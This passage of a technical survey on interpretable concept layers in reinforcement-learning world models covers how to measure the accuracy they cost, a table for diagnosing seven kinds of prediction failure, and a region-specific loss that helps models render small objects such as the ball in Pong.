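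The finished model's prediction error is 0.9 pixels higher than that of the side-branch model, which was trained with the same labels. This difference is a better estimate of the accuracy lost by making predictions pass through the concepts than the 0.4-pixel difference from the plain model, which was trained without labels.

Detecting a small difference between models takes many runs. If runs of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.4 pixels. The 4.6-pixel difference is then well beyond chance, but the 0.4-pixel difference is not. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs, or 12 of each model.

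Removing the residual can reduce accuracy even when no concept is missing, because the predictor may be too simple to use the concepts well. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studied concept classifiers and found that flexible predictors with a sufficient set of concepts could be highly accurate without their side channel. On the task of adding handwritten digits, models with a linear predictor were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. The interpretable ones were very inaccurate, although the concepts were sufficient. A builder who sees a large loss should therefore also try a more flexible predictor.

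### Seven causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Symptom | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Later predictions are wrong although the current concept values are right | Predict the next values from the true concepts, then add the latent state as an input | Add the concept or a residual channel |
| Coarse categories | Errors cluster where a value moves from one category to the next | Repeat the prediction with exact values | Use finer categories or continuous values |
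| Wrong labels | Concept error stays high although the decoded images are right | Relabel a few hundred frames by a better method | Correct the labels |
| Competing losses | One error rises when another falls | Vary the loss weights, or cut one head's gradient at a time | Rebalance the losses or enlarge the state |
| Neglected small object | Image error is low overall but high on the object | Measure image error by region | Add a loss on that region |
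| Drift in imagination | Predictions are good at 1 step and poor at 15 | Give the model a real frame every few steps | Train on several steps at once, or shorten the rollouts |
| Changed environment | Errors rise on new episodes but not on old recordings | Run the same frozen model on both | Collect new data, or edit the rule that changed |

It makes sense to check for wrong labels and a changed environment first, because neither check requires retraining the world model.

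Velocity is the typical missing concept. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave image-based models the true velocities on CartPole, latent rollout consistency after ten steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent for TD-MPC2 and from 96.7 to 99.6 per cent for LeWM, but fell from 63.8 to 37.9 per cent for DreamerV3. Supplying a missing concept as an input does not always improve the rollouts, so the builder has to measure them again.

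Coarse categories can cause uncertainty even when the list of concepts is complete. Suppose the model stores the ball's height in bands of 8 pixels and the ball moves 2 pixels per step. The ball enters a new band every fourth step, but the current band alone doesn't determine which step that will be. The model can therefore only assign a probability of one quarter to entering a new band on the next step, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per step even though the movement is regular.

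Some label errors have a recognisable pattern. If the labels lag one frame behind the images, a ball that moves 2 pixels per step will always seem to be 2 pixels off in its direction of travel. Shifting all labels by one step and measuring the error again would reveal the lag.

Whether losses compete depends on the task. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which applies a Dreamer-style model to simulated driving, reports a return of 371.4 when the decoder, reward and continue heads all shaped the latent state, 280.8 when only the decoder did, and −5.6 when only the reward and continue heads did. These heads' losses helped each other, so suspecting that a loss competes with the concept loss isn't enough reason to remove it.

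Training on several steps at once can reduce drift, but some models benefit more than others. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a variant of LeWM that predicts several horizons directly and depends on this training. Without it, the variant has a reported success rate of 84.5 per cent on a planning task, slightly below the original LeWM's 85.8. Adding a similar training loss to the original LeWM did not bring the same benefit.

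*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the world model to detect changes in the environment, which can sharply reduce an agent's performance. In Dreamer, a sudden, lasting rise in the KL divergence between posterior and prior would be a natural sign of such a change, because it means that the model keeps mispredicting new frames.

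### Extra loss on the ball

A model can neglect a small object, such as the ball in Pong. Suppose the ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, and leaving it out makes each of those pixels wrong by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared error rises by 4 × 0.36/4,096 ≈ 0.00035. An invisible error of 0.02 in every pixel would add 0.0004, so removing it would reduce the training loss slightly more than drawing the ball would.

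Lu and colleagues tested a remedy, which they call concept-guided spatial regularization. It adds a second image loss that covers only the ball:

```
L_world   =  L_image  +  λ · L_region  +  L_other

L_region  =  Σ_p m_p (x_p − x̂_p)²  /  max( 1, Σ_p m_p )
```

Here x is the real image and x̂ the predicted one. The mask m is 1 on the ball's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the weight of the new term. L_other contains the remaining losses, such as those for reward and dynamics. Dividing by the size of the mask makes the new term independent of the object's size, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when there is no ball. In the example, leaving out the ball now adds another 0.36λ to the loss. At λ = 0.1, this is about 100 times what the missing ball adds to the ordinary loss. Because the mask comes from the real image, the new term doesn't penalise a false ball drawn elsewhere.

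The segmentation model SAM2 produced the masks from a few frames that people had marked by hand. The world models trained on a fixed set of 100,000 steps recorded by DIAMOND, with three runs per setting. A new policy then learned inside each frozen model from the generated images alone, with the same training procedure for all five. The last column shows what the same weights achieved when the world models trained on frames recorded by STORM instead:

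| World model | Without the extra loss | With it | Gain | Gain on STORM's frames, same weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the five models improved by 5.8 to 12.0 points. The imagined games also looked better in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. In DreamerV3, the ball now stayed visible and bounced off the paddle. STORM's main fault was that its paddle didn't respond to commands, which a sharper ball doesn't help with.

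The gains are probably overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for each model and reported the best score. When they tested the chosen weights on STORM's frames, which they had not used to choose them, two models gained about 2 points, TWISTER gained nothing and DreamerV3 got worse. With weights chosen anew for those frames, the four models gained between 1.8 and 4.6 points. The score is also sensitive to the weight. For DreamerV3 on the original frames, a weight ten times larger or ten times smaller than the best one lowered the score to −21.0, below the score without any extra loss. At the larger weight, learning about the ball may have kept the model from learning other things it needed.

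The method works only for concepts that occupy a definite part of the image, which excludes velocity and the rules of the game. It also adds no concept variable, so the latent state remains as unreadable as before. The experiment is evidence that a world model can neglect an important concept and that more training signal can partly correct this. It does not measure how much a concept layer reduces accuracy.

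### Direct measurements of that cost

No published study appears to have run the whole sequence of comparisons on a Dreamer-style model and reported prediction error at each stage. Balloch trained most of the necessary models for CBWM, including the layer without labels, but judged the predicted images by eye and never removed the residual channel. Tamassia and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with symbolic reward heads that had no labels, some labels or full labels, but they measured return rather than prediction error. The results for object-centric agents are likewise game scores. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* does report concept accuracy over long rollouts, but its comparison with LeWM changes the encoder, the transition and the training signal together.

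Two experiments measured the effect of narrowing a layer, but not the effect of making it represent concepts. *Reward Observability* reduced a reward head's input from 272 numbers to the 16 in z, which had no assigned meanings, and left everything else unchanged. On LunarLander, the agent then learned slowly and never reached the return of the unrestricted version. This suggests that narrowing the reward head's input can hurt performance when the reward depends on history, but the experiment used only one random seed. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) found that removing an ordinary, unlabelled bottleneck from a model of robot dynamics was one of its key improvements.

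Fu and colleagues come closer to a labelled design, since part of their model's latent state has to match the robot's joint positions. Their model had the lowest error in predicting its own latent states on nearly all tasks, but other models, including DreamerV3, predicted images better on visually complex tasks. The latent errors aren't directly comparable, because each model's error is in its own units. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of matching joint positions.

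The most direct measurement comes from language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of language model with and without a concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer, which included a residual channel, made the models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. World models lack a controlled comparison of this kind. The result may not carry over to them, because the language-model loss measures predictions made from real text, whereas a world model's rollout feeds each prediction into the next. An equally small drop in accuracy per step could therefore become large after 15 steps.

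Few world models provide concept values that a tester can check. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that present a world model and found only 6 whose models let a user query the state of an object or a physical parameter while the model runs. For the others, a tester has to build a probe or a detector before measuring the error of a single concept.
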